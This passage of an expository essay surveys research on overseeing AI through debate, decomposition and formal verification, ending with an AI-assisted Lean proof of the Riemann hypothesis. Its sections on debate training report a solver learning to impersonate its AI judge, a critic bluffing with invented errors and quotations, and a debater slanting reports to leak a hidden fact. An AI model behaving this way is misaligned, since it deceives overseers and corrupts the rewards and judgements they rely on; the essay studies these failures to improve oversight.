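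A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that AI debaters could help judges. It used similar stories, with GPT-4-Turbo arguing and both people and AI models judging. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments for each turn, and another model picked the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. A consultant arguing for a false answer has no opponent, but in a debate both sides become more persuasive.

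Human judges who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The questions may have helped the judges understand the story better without changing their verdicts, but accuracy figures can't show that.

The judges had no prior opinions about these stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many had firm views. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

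### When the judge can see the evidence

In the story experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and much of the benefit may have come simply from passing it on. An overseer of advanced AI may have the opposite problem, seeing all the code but lacking the skill to assess it. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on tasks such as mathematics, programming and logic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the team's finding that debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model.

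Their own results with AI judges were also mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the facts from training, so they had little to gain.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and others studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between overseer and AI. They measured the gap in Elo points, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They compared debate with three other games, such as one in which an overseer looks for a hidden backdoor in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but that all four rates fell as the overseen AI got stronger.

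Elasky and colleagues asked when debate gives a weaker judge a better basis for rewarding a stronger model. In their version, one AI proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then labels the solution right or wrong, and these labels could serve as rewards in training. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and scored judges separately on right and wrong solutions so that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

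Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. For example, if the critic named an input that would make a program fail, the judge could work through the program with that input. In the other two, the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a judge may have to understand some of the problem itself even to reach a reliable verdict.

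That work may not need much debate. The judges did just as well when they saw only the critic's opening statement, without the rebuttals.

### Training the debaters

The debaters might also learn from a debate. Irving and colleagues proposed the game as a way to train them, hoping that winning would require honesty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model gets its reward from an AI judge. The model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

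One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved a problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob". A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, Alice received a score of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers also trained Alice without Bob for comparison.

Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Alice learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, this did not happen. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and stayed near its peak. Training on the known correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because nobody can tell when accuracy has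 begun to fall on a task with no known answers.

The debates themselves were less admirable. The researchers had to limit Bob to 150 words because in early trials it won almost every time by writing at length. They told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for winning and learned to attack them anyway, often by quibbling over the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting it to fifty words and turning off its reasoning, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing errors and quotations from Alice, and the judge often believed Bob. Yet when Alice could reply, Alice reached nearly the same accuracy as under the stronger judge. A debate can thus help train a good solver even when it would give a human reader false beliefs about the solution.

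The judge decided only whether the final answer was right, so Alice could win with a faulty argument. The researchers also kept the judge model fixed, so it learned nothing from one debate to the next. In a similar experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the answers improved but the critic increasingly won by deceiving the judge.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines what debaters can learn in principle. The PSPACE theorem shows that a winning strategy exists for the debater who is right, but not that training will find it. In the paper's model, the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides. A question arrives, one debater proposes yes or no, and both argue. They then see the judge's verdict, but are never told the true answer.

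It can be proved that, for some problems, debaters who try to beat each other can never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The argument that wins a debate need not be the one that reveals most about how the judge thinks. Cooperation is risky if the debaters share an interest in deceiving the judge, but the proof excludes this risk by assuming that cooperating debaters want to find the truth.

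They also show that wrong verdicts can make a learner err far more often. For any number d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong k times, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10, each wrong verdict can lead to roughly ten mistakes. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k errors, each error adds only about one mistake in the long run. The d × k result is a worst case, and Kenton and colleagues got useful training from a judge that often erred. But a judge who is right 88% of the time, as in the study by Khan and colleagues, still gives 12 wrong verdicts in every hundred.

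### True statements that mislead

Even when a debate ends in the right verdict, the debaters can choose how to present the facts. In the example of the wells, the first debater could have grouped the figures by owner instead of by region. The total would be the same, but the judge might blame one company. An opponent who wants to win has no reason to object, because every figure is true and the grouping doesn't affect the verdict.

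Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this freedom in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* by considering a debater that has a second, hidden aim and pursues it only as far as it can without losing too often. In their mathematical example, one side reports a probability at each step and the other may challenge it. The judge has to tolerate small errors because it can only estimate the true probability from samples.

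Suppose the true probability is 70% and the judge will accept any report from 69.9% to 70.1%. The debater could consistently report slightly too high if some hidden fact is true and slightly too low if it is false. No single report would be worth challenging, but someone who knew the true probabilities could compare them with hundreds of reports and work out the hidden fact. Holland and colleagues show that the information conveyed this way grows with the square of the bias, and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until the fact is fully revealed. They propose an extra check for biases that persist over several rounds, which reduces the debater's room to bias its reports but doesn't eliminate it.

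This result concerns the information in a transcript. Nobody in the study read a debate, so it does not show that true but slanted arguments mislead people. The concern is still reasonable. Holland and colleagues cite evidence that AI models can manipulate beliefs by choosing which facts to present, without saying anything directly false. A judge who already knew about wells might wonder why the debater had grouped them by owner, but a judge who learned about them only from the debate would have nothing to compare the debater's account with.

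### What judges could do afterwards

Nearly all these studies score the judge's answer, and some also score how well the judge's confidence matched it. Khan and colleagues also had their human judges explain their decisions. They used the explanations to help choose the best 21 of 30 judges, and later to find out why some verdicts were wrong. The most common cause in debates was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. The explanations might also show whether a debate leaves people with better reasons than a consultancy does, but the study's main results concern accuracy and confidence.

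Carro and colleagues came closer to testing for understanding, in experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges in each group began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. When judges answered the same question before and after a debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

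Another group of judges watched a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. For example, after a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for judges who answered the debated question. Because these figures are so close, Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions.

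The evidence for this is weak. The margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% that guessing would give. The two groups' true accuracies could differ by 13 points or more in either direction. A larger study might well find a real effect, but it would not show that judges understood much. The researchers wrote the questions so that the true answers on each topic fitted one general belief, and told the debaters to argue in line with it. A judge who had learned only that supersonic airliners once carried passengers could get both questions right. A better test would be a question that this fact doesn't settle, such as whether cheaper fuel would have kept the airliners in service.

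In another part of the study, small groups of judges discussed the question for three to ten minutes after watching the debate. They could combine what each had learned, but accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. With only two possible answers, though, a judge's understanding could improve a good deal without changing their choice. Researchers could test for this by asking judges to explain the answer without the transcript and comparing their explanations with those of people who had spent the same time reading about the subject.

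### The case for settling for a verdict

Supporters of debate can reply that it wasn't designed to educate the judge. In the proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debates take place during training, and afterwards the AI can state its answer without a debate or a judge. If training has made the AI honest, the debates have served their purpose, whatever the judges remember of them. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the final score, and the winner is probably the better player.

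In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) defend a similar position for a person who questions a single AI. Their goal is "verifiability without transparency". The person doesn't need to know how the AI reached its answer, provided that each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. Suppose the AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one, checking one at random has at least a 1 in 50 chance of revealing the problem. With enough checks, the person can make the risk of accepting a false claim as small as they like.

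Adding checks makes it more likely that a true claim is rejected, because people make mistakes and a single failed check leads to rejection. If the person does each check correctly 99% of the time and the AI always answers properly, a true claim has about an 82% chance of passing 20 checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a number of checks that keeps the risks of rejecting true claims and accepting false ones both low. They tested their approach only with AI models in the person's role, so they did not measure how reliably people carry out the checks.

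This defence works where a reliable check exists and the verdict answers the question that matters. It is harder to apply to the debates researchers have run. The best result with human judges was 88%, on questions about short stories, and some AI judges that could see all the evidence gained nothing from debate. The defence also depends on the opponent finding the false step, which isn't always possible. And if the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study are typical, a debate improves the verdict only when the judge can test what the debaters say. A judge who understands too little to do that may not reach a reliable verdict either.

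How much the judge needs to learn also depends on how the answer will be used. A health ministry setting a budget may need only the total, 137 contaminated wells. An engineer has to know which wells they are, and the debate identified only those in one town. The engineer could ask for the full list and hold another debate about it. A debate about why the wells are contaminated would be harder to settle, because the judge could not check the answer by testing one well.

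## If every part has been checked, has the whole been checked?

In the debate about the wells, the judge could trust the national total because it was the sum of ten regional figures, and adding them takes no judgement. Combining the parts of a computer-checked proof, such as the one of Fermat's Last Theorem, is just as easy, because Lean also checks that the parts fit together.

In most of the work that an oversight pipeline has to judge, overseers are only fairly sure about their parts, and they may disagree with one another. The 20 code reviewers missed a flaw that lay between two parts, but recombination can also fail when there is no such gap and everyone has done a good job.

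### A hundred steps at 99%

Suppose a conclusion needs all of its 100 steps to be right, and each step has a 99% chance of being right after somebody has checked it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Someone who approves the whole because every step passed will therefore be wrong more often than not, even though the reviewers of individual steps are almost always right. To be 99% sure of the whole, each step would have to be 99.99% reliable.

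Repeated checks, such as the triple checks Christiano proposed for HCH, can make the whole reliable, but they help much less if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If a second reviewer catches nine tenths of the errors the first one missed, each step becomes 99.9% reliable and the whole about 90%. A third reviewer who catches nine tenths of the remaining errors brings the whole to 99%.

The 37% figure also depends on the steps being independent. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) gives the limits that apply when nobody knows how the errors are related. If the steps have probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>m</sub> of being right, the chance that all of them are right is at most the smallest of these probabilities and at least their sum minus (m − 1), or zero if that is negative. For 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be right, that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

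If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right can be anywhere from 0% to 99%. It is 99% if the errors always occur together, so that the steps are either all right or all wrong. It is 0% if exactly one step is wrong each time, with every step equally likely to be the wrong one. Reviewers who each check only one step can't tell these cases apart, because each step is right 99% of the time in both.

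### Three overseers and two premises

Disagreement causes a different problem. Suppose three overseers must decide whether a new AI model is safe to release. They agree that it is safe if the safety tests cover every serious danger (p) and the model wasn't hiding anything when it took them (q). They vote as follows.

| | Tests cover every danger (p) | Model hid nothing (q) | Safe (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
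| First overseer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second overseer | Yes | No | No |
| Third overseer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each overseer is consistent, but different majorities accept p, accept q and reject "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Boyd's three people who disagree about the causes of an event are in the same position. The conflict can get much worse with more premises. If 20 overseers each reject a different one of 20 premises, every premise passes by 19 votes to one, but nobody believes the conclusion that all 20 are true.

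The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises or only on the conclusion, but the two methods carry different risks. Suppose each overseer judges each premise correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent. If the model is safe, the group clears it about 80% of the time by voting on the premises and about 70% by voting on the conclusion. If one premise is false, the group wrongly clears the model about 9% of the time by voting on the premises and about 7% by voting on the conclusion. A developer who fears a dangerous release more than a delay might therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion.

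A pipeline that divides the work may not have this option. If one team judges only p and another judges only q, nobody has formed an opinion about the conclusion, so the teams can't vote on it or discover that most of them would have rejected it. Someone who later asks why the model is safe will get a majority answer on each premise, but might not find anyone who believes both.

### The step that neither debater can find

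Debate relies on the opponent to find the faulty step in an argument, which perfect debaters could always do. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics questions before human judges, the debater with the wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. One step is false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent is an expert who knows for other reasons that the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being the faulty one. The judge checks one step and probably finds nothing wrong.

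Now suppose that the conclusion is true and all 100 steps are right. A dishonest opponent can make the same complaint, and the judge will again find nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding the false step in the first debate, the judge would have to check 95 steps, which is the work debate was meant to save. The judge in the debate about the wells avoided this only because the opponent knew which figures were false.

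The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano show how to construct an argument in formal logic whose error the debater can't locate. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks another statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. (In logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false.) The debater can split each claim in a similar way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of them false, and nobody who is unsure about A and the other chosen statements can tell which.

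Another of their examples concerns RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater could pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in a real debate, because the opponent could explain that factors are hard to find, so the failure to find one proves little. In the physics debates, though, an expert's suspicion might rest only on a feeling, gained from solving many problems, that this approach would get messy, and a judge has no way to check that feeling.

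A judge who rejected every long argument that depends on all of its steps could reject honest arguments too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it. Experts can know an answer without such an argument, because they have concepts that shorten the reasoning and know from experience when to trust them. An argument for laypeople has to spell everything out, and experts may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it.

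The expert in these debates understands some of what the judge doesn't. The expert can see that the conclusion doesn't fit with everything else they know about physics, but under the rules of debate they get credit only for finding a faulty step. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness. If the person at the top divides a question into subquestions that the AI can't answer reliably, the tree may look just like a good one unless somebody checks all of it.

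### Betting on the odds

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's job so that it no longer has to find the error. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true and how the truth of one is related to the truth of another. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors.

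In a one-round version of the 100-step argument, the estimator predicts that exactly one step is false, with every step equally likely to be the false one. Each step then has a 99% chance of being true, but the chance that all of them are true is zero, consistent with the estimator's prediction that the conclusion is false. Suppose the prover bets that 99% is too low for one step. It gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Since 99 of the 100 steps are true, the prover gains nothing on average. Betting that 99% is too high does no better, so the estimator defeats the argument without identifying the false step.

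Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. A prover that knows the right answers, and has a suitable argument for them, can secure a certain average payoff whatever the estimator does. For every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average payoff to little more than its proportion of right answers would earn. If both sides play well, the prover therefore correctly answers all but a small fraction of questions. This result holds on average, so the judge can still favour the wrong side in a particular debate.

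The estimator needs only a fixed multiple of the prover's computing power, but the multiple may be enormous. In the proof it includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, this factor alone is about a billion, so in practice the prover would have to split a 100-step argument into a few pieces at a time. The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers. It shows that a good estimator exists but leaves open how training would find one.

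The other requirement is that the argument be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim, however the errors are related, lead to an error of at most ρ × ε in the probability of the conclusion. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, and an error of 1% in each step could make the estimate for the conclusion completely wrong.

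An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

When an argument isn't stable, the estimator can claim that some unidentified step is false, which defeats both true and false arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the method will reject some true answers because it can't tell them from false answers with similar arguments, so the method is meant to be safe even when it isn't useful. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. This would still leave out long chains of informal reasoning in which every step matters, like those in the physics debates.

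### Fifty papers out of 99

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler set of rules for the same kind of argument. Suppose a debater defends a statistical assumption by claiming that 66 of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. If most of the papers don't support it, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim, and ten random picks have about a 94% chance of finding at least one.

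If the debater claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could change the result, and a random check might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Under the new rules, the debater loses if the opponent points out this sensitivity, and the opponent doesn't have to work out which papers are bad. This guarantee applies to each question, not only on average like the one for prover-estimator debate.

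Each paper may rest on further claims, and those on others. If there are five levels, and at each one the debate has a one in four chance of moving from a false claim to a false claim beneath it, a single run has at least one chance in 1,024 of ending at a false claim. About 3,100 runs would expose a false conclusion 95% of the time. If each claim rests on 99 others, checking everything would mean looking at about 9.5 billion claims.

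Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better if human judgement is available only as answers to one question at a time. Fragility is therefore not limited to one method. If one wrong step would make even the best argument for a true conclusion collapse, a debate of this kind must either check nearly all of that argument or reject it. An opponent that could recognise faulty steps in some other way might do better, but obfuscated arguments prevent opponents from doing this.

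There is little evidence yet about how these methods work in training. Guan and Hou describe their study in *When Debate Fails* (2026) as the first to train language models on the full prover-estimator method. They used small models and questions about long texts. Their smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and even a larger prover often split a claim into subclaims that were barely relevant to it. They could train only shallow debates and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test whether the method solves the problem it was designed for.

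### Ten papers and one assumption

Random checks work only if the checker can tell whether a paper is sound. If all the papers share a mistaken assumption that the checker also accepts, every check will pass.

Bowkis and colleagues see this as part of the danger of relying on AI agents for safety research, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Much of the research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A developer can't safely deploy a model to see whether it does serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

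Some failures would occur in individual pieces of research. Bowkis and colleagues call these output failures. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to stop making the mistakes people notice and keep making the ones they don't. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer might not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could let the model under test work out what the test is for. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and some of it may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

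Aggregation failures occur when researchers combine sound papers wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which agents produce ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). All ten may assume the same theory of how AI models behave, so they may not be ten separate reasons for confidence. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them may be worthless.

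Suppose that each of the ten papers has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. Now suppose that the shared theory has a 5% chance of being false, and that all ten papers mislead if it is. Each paper can still have a 10% chance of misleading overall, so a reviewer who assesses each paper separately will reach the same figure as before. But the chance that all ten mislead is now at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher. Ten more papers that rely on the same theory would not bring it below 5%.

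*SCAFFOLD* (2026) gives a standard formula for how many independent pieces of evidence a correlated set is worth: n pieces are worth n / [1 + (n − 1)r], where r is the correlation between any two. In the example, r is about 0.47 if the papers' other errors are independent, so the ten papers are worth about 1.9. Even this is too optimistic, because two independent papers would both mislead only 1% of the time, and the ten all mislead together more often than that. The formula measures how much an average of the ten results would vary, not how often they all fail together. *SCAFFOLD* also warns against applying it directly when the correlation is unknown, and people writing a safety assessment usually wouldn't know it.

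AI research teams can make correlated errors for many reasons. Their agents may share a model and its training data, their human reviewers may share biases, and their studies may use the same methods. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to adopt an error from another source if the error matches an answer it already finds plausible. If the author and the reviewer are copies of one model, they may well find the same wrong answers plausible.

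Comparing the papers two at a time won't reveal every connection. If you toss two fair coins, you can record three facts: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this becomes unreliable at once.

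Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of scalable oversight can handle this. In most of them, recombination is simple. A debate, for example, usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, so if all the subclaims are true, the conclusion is too. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and somebody must work out how they are related. Some subtasks also remain hard to judge. Experts could disagree, for instance, about how much an experiment on a specially trained model reveals about the next real model. Splitting the work still helps if such questions are easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often they are.

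Prover-estimator debate partly accounts for these relations. The estimator says how the subclaims are connected, and stability limits the damage from any pattern of errors. But the limit can be weak. If two thirds of the papers support a claim and each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong, the limit on the majority's chance of being wrong is 4 × 10%, or 40%. The theory also treats a person's final judgement as correct, so it offers no protection if people share the mistaken assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the unsolved problems.

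### Fewer papers, or a map of them

One remedy is to base the assessment on less evidence, since ten papers can be related in far fewer ways than a thousand. An AI could pick out the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest compactification, in which an AI periodically writes a few new papers that capture what the whole body of research has found. A second AI would try to predict the original research's conclusions from the new papers alone, and the first AI would score higher when those predictions were better. People could read the new papers closely. But if all the original studies relied on a false theory, new papers that repeated it could still score well, so compactification helps only if readers notice the assumption.

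Another remedy is to map the connections. Some engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have proposed Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each claim depends on others. For the ten papers, such a map would show one theory with ten lines leading from it, and the 5% risk would be hard to overlook. But the map can include only the connections somebody has thought of.

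Bowkis and colleagues suggest compactification as future research and report no test of it. They also propose testing whether AI agents combine correlated evidence correctly by having them predict sets of related events.

Studies of AI forecasting have tried simpler versions of the mapping idea. *LEAP* (2026) describes a method that groups evidence by source and keeps one piece from each group, so that five web pages quoting the same report count only once. This works for copies, but ten studies that share a theory and report different experiments are harder to handle, because discarding nine of them would lose real information. Recognising that evidence has a common origin is also not enough. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites research in which models picked up on such cues but did not necessarily use them.

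Combining evidence also requires consistent probabilities. If the chance of rain is 30%, and a match has a 10% chance of going ahead in rain and a 90% chance otherwise, the overall chance that it goes ahead must be 66%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading language models on this rule, the law of total probability. The models differed about 4.5-fold in how closely they followed it, and where a model kept breaking the rule, its answers were more likely to be wrong. A developer could run a test like this on an AI before asking it to combine ten papers into one estimate of risk.

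## Is a verified answer enough if nobody understands it?

People who rely on ten safety papers that share an assumption can't be sure the papers' verdict is correct. In mathematics, a computer can remove almost all of that doubt, which makes it easier to see what people still lack when they have a correct verdict and little else. In November 2026, a mathematician and an AI proved the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, but nobody, including the mathematician, could explain the whole proof.

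### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates that there are about 78,628 primes up to one million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The hypothesis implies that for every x from 2,657 upwards, the error is less than √x × ln x / 8π, which is about 550 when x is a million. The hypothesis itself concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

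ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

and extends it to complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17.5 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a short announcement but no paper. At ten words a line and 250 words a minute, which is faster than anyone reads Lean, it would take nearly six years of full-time work to read. Alpöge at first said the written version was over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke, and that the real one was about 60,000.

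Alpöge openly said that he had mastered little of the argument. He had found a surprisingly simple proof of a known, related theorem, and he steered Claude towards a setting where the same idea might work for ordinary primes. From there, he said, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). He warned that parts of his outline paraphrased a summary by Claude and might make no sense. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had followed a proof that number theorists already understood, but no such proof existed here.

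### Four checks in a day

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. They had checked that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid.

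The formal statement existed before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib. The project also proved known results, such as Dirichlet's theorem, which implies that infinitely many primes end in 7. Proving these results helped test the definitions, because a mistake in them would probably have surfaced in the process. The statement is also short. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two of the 175,187 files contain everything that Alpöge claims, and the rest contain only the proof.

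A dishonest author could try to change the statement's meaning by altering a definition it depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by confirming that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. The communities also ran several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them.

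Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude carry out programming tasks. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also used it for his checks, as he explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude thus helped both write and check the proof, but correlated errors pose little danger here because whether the proof passes depends on the checking programs, which anyone can rerun.

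Even this verdict depends on people understanding what the zeta function is and why the checkers are reliable. Unlike the proof, both are small enough for one person to study.

### What people have learned since

A few days after the certification, Kevin Buzzard, who had helped check the Fermat proof, told a reporter, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." By then, people had started to shorten and explain the proof, usually with the help of AI.

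On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic released a version written with Claude. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and a longer edition for human readers. Rubinstein puts the longer edition at 300,000 lines, while Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counted 478,000. Depending on the count, it is roughly four or six times as long as the compact edition, because making a proof easier to follow often means adding to it.

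Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, found that the readable edition then stopped shrinking. Contributors had made more than 2,000 further changes by 27 November, but the edition was still about 480,000 lines long. He thinks people can't shorten it much by tidying and will need a new idea.

People do know the outline of the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three steps:

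- Certain sums over the primes up to x never rise much above √x while x is in particular long stretches, such as from a million to a billion. There are stretches like this as far out as you care to look.
- If the zeta function had a zero with a real part above ½, these sums would rise higher than that. So there is no such zero.
- The zeros are symmetrical, so a zero with a real part of 0.4 would come with another at 0.6, which the second step rules out. The real part must therefore be exactly ½.

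Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well. The difficulty is all in the first, which uses theta lifts, a way of carrying a highly symmetrical function from one setting to another. The proof chains together about √x lifts, a length Claude suggested, so it needs about 1,000 when x is a million.

Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, covers part of the first step. It reduces the bound on the sums to 13 hypotheses in classical language, but doesn't prove any of them outright. McBurnett lists other attempts, including a 73-page account in which Jimmie Adriazola specifies the steps he takes on trust. By 1 December, the number theorist Jack Thorne was lecturing on the proof in Cambridge to hundreds of mathematicians, according to Plus Maths in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

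Of the three things a pipeline can provide, the correct verdict came first by a long way. The ability to answer new questions followed surprisingly soon. Within ten days, the company Axiom Math had extended the method to similar functions for whole families of number systems, although the result still assumes three published theorems. Using an idea in a new case is a standard test of understanding, but the people and AI systems involved passed it before anyone was known to grasp the whole proof.

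Readers of an explanation also need to know that it describes the proof the computer checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about another AI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They found that its Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. A reader who learned that Lean had accepted "the proof" could wrongly take that as a reason to trust the written argument.

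### Readable proofs, right and wrong

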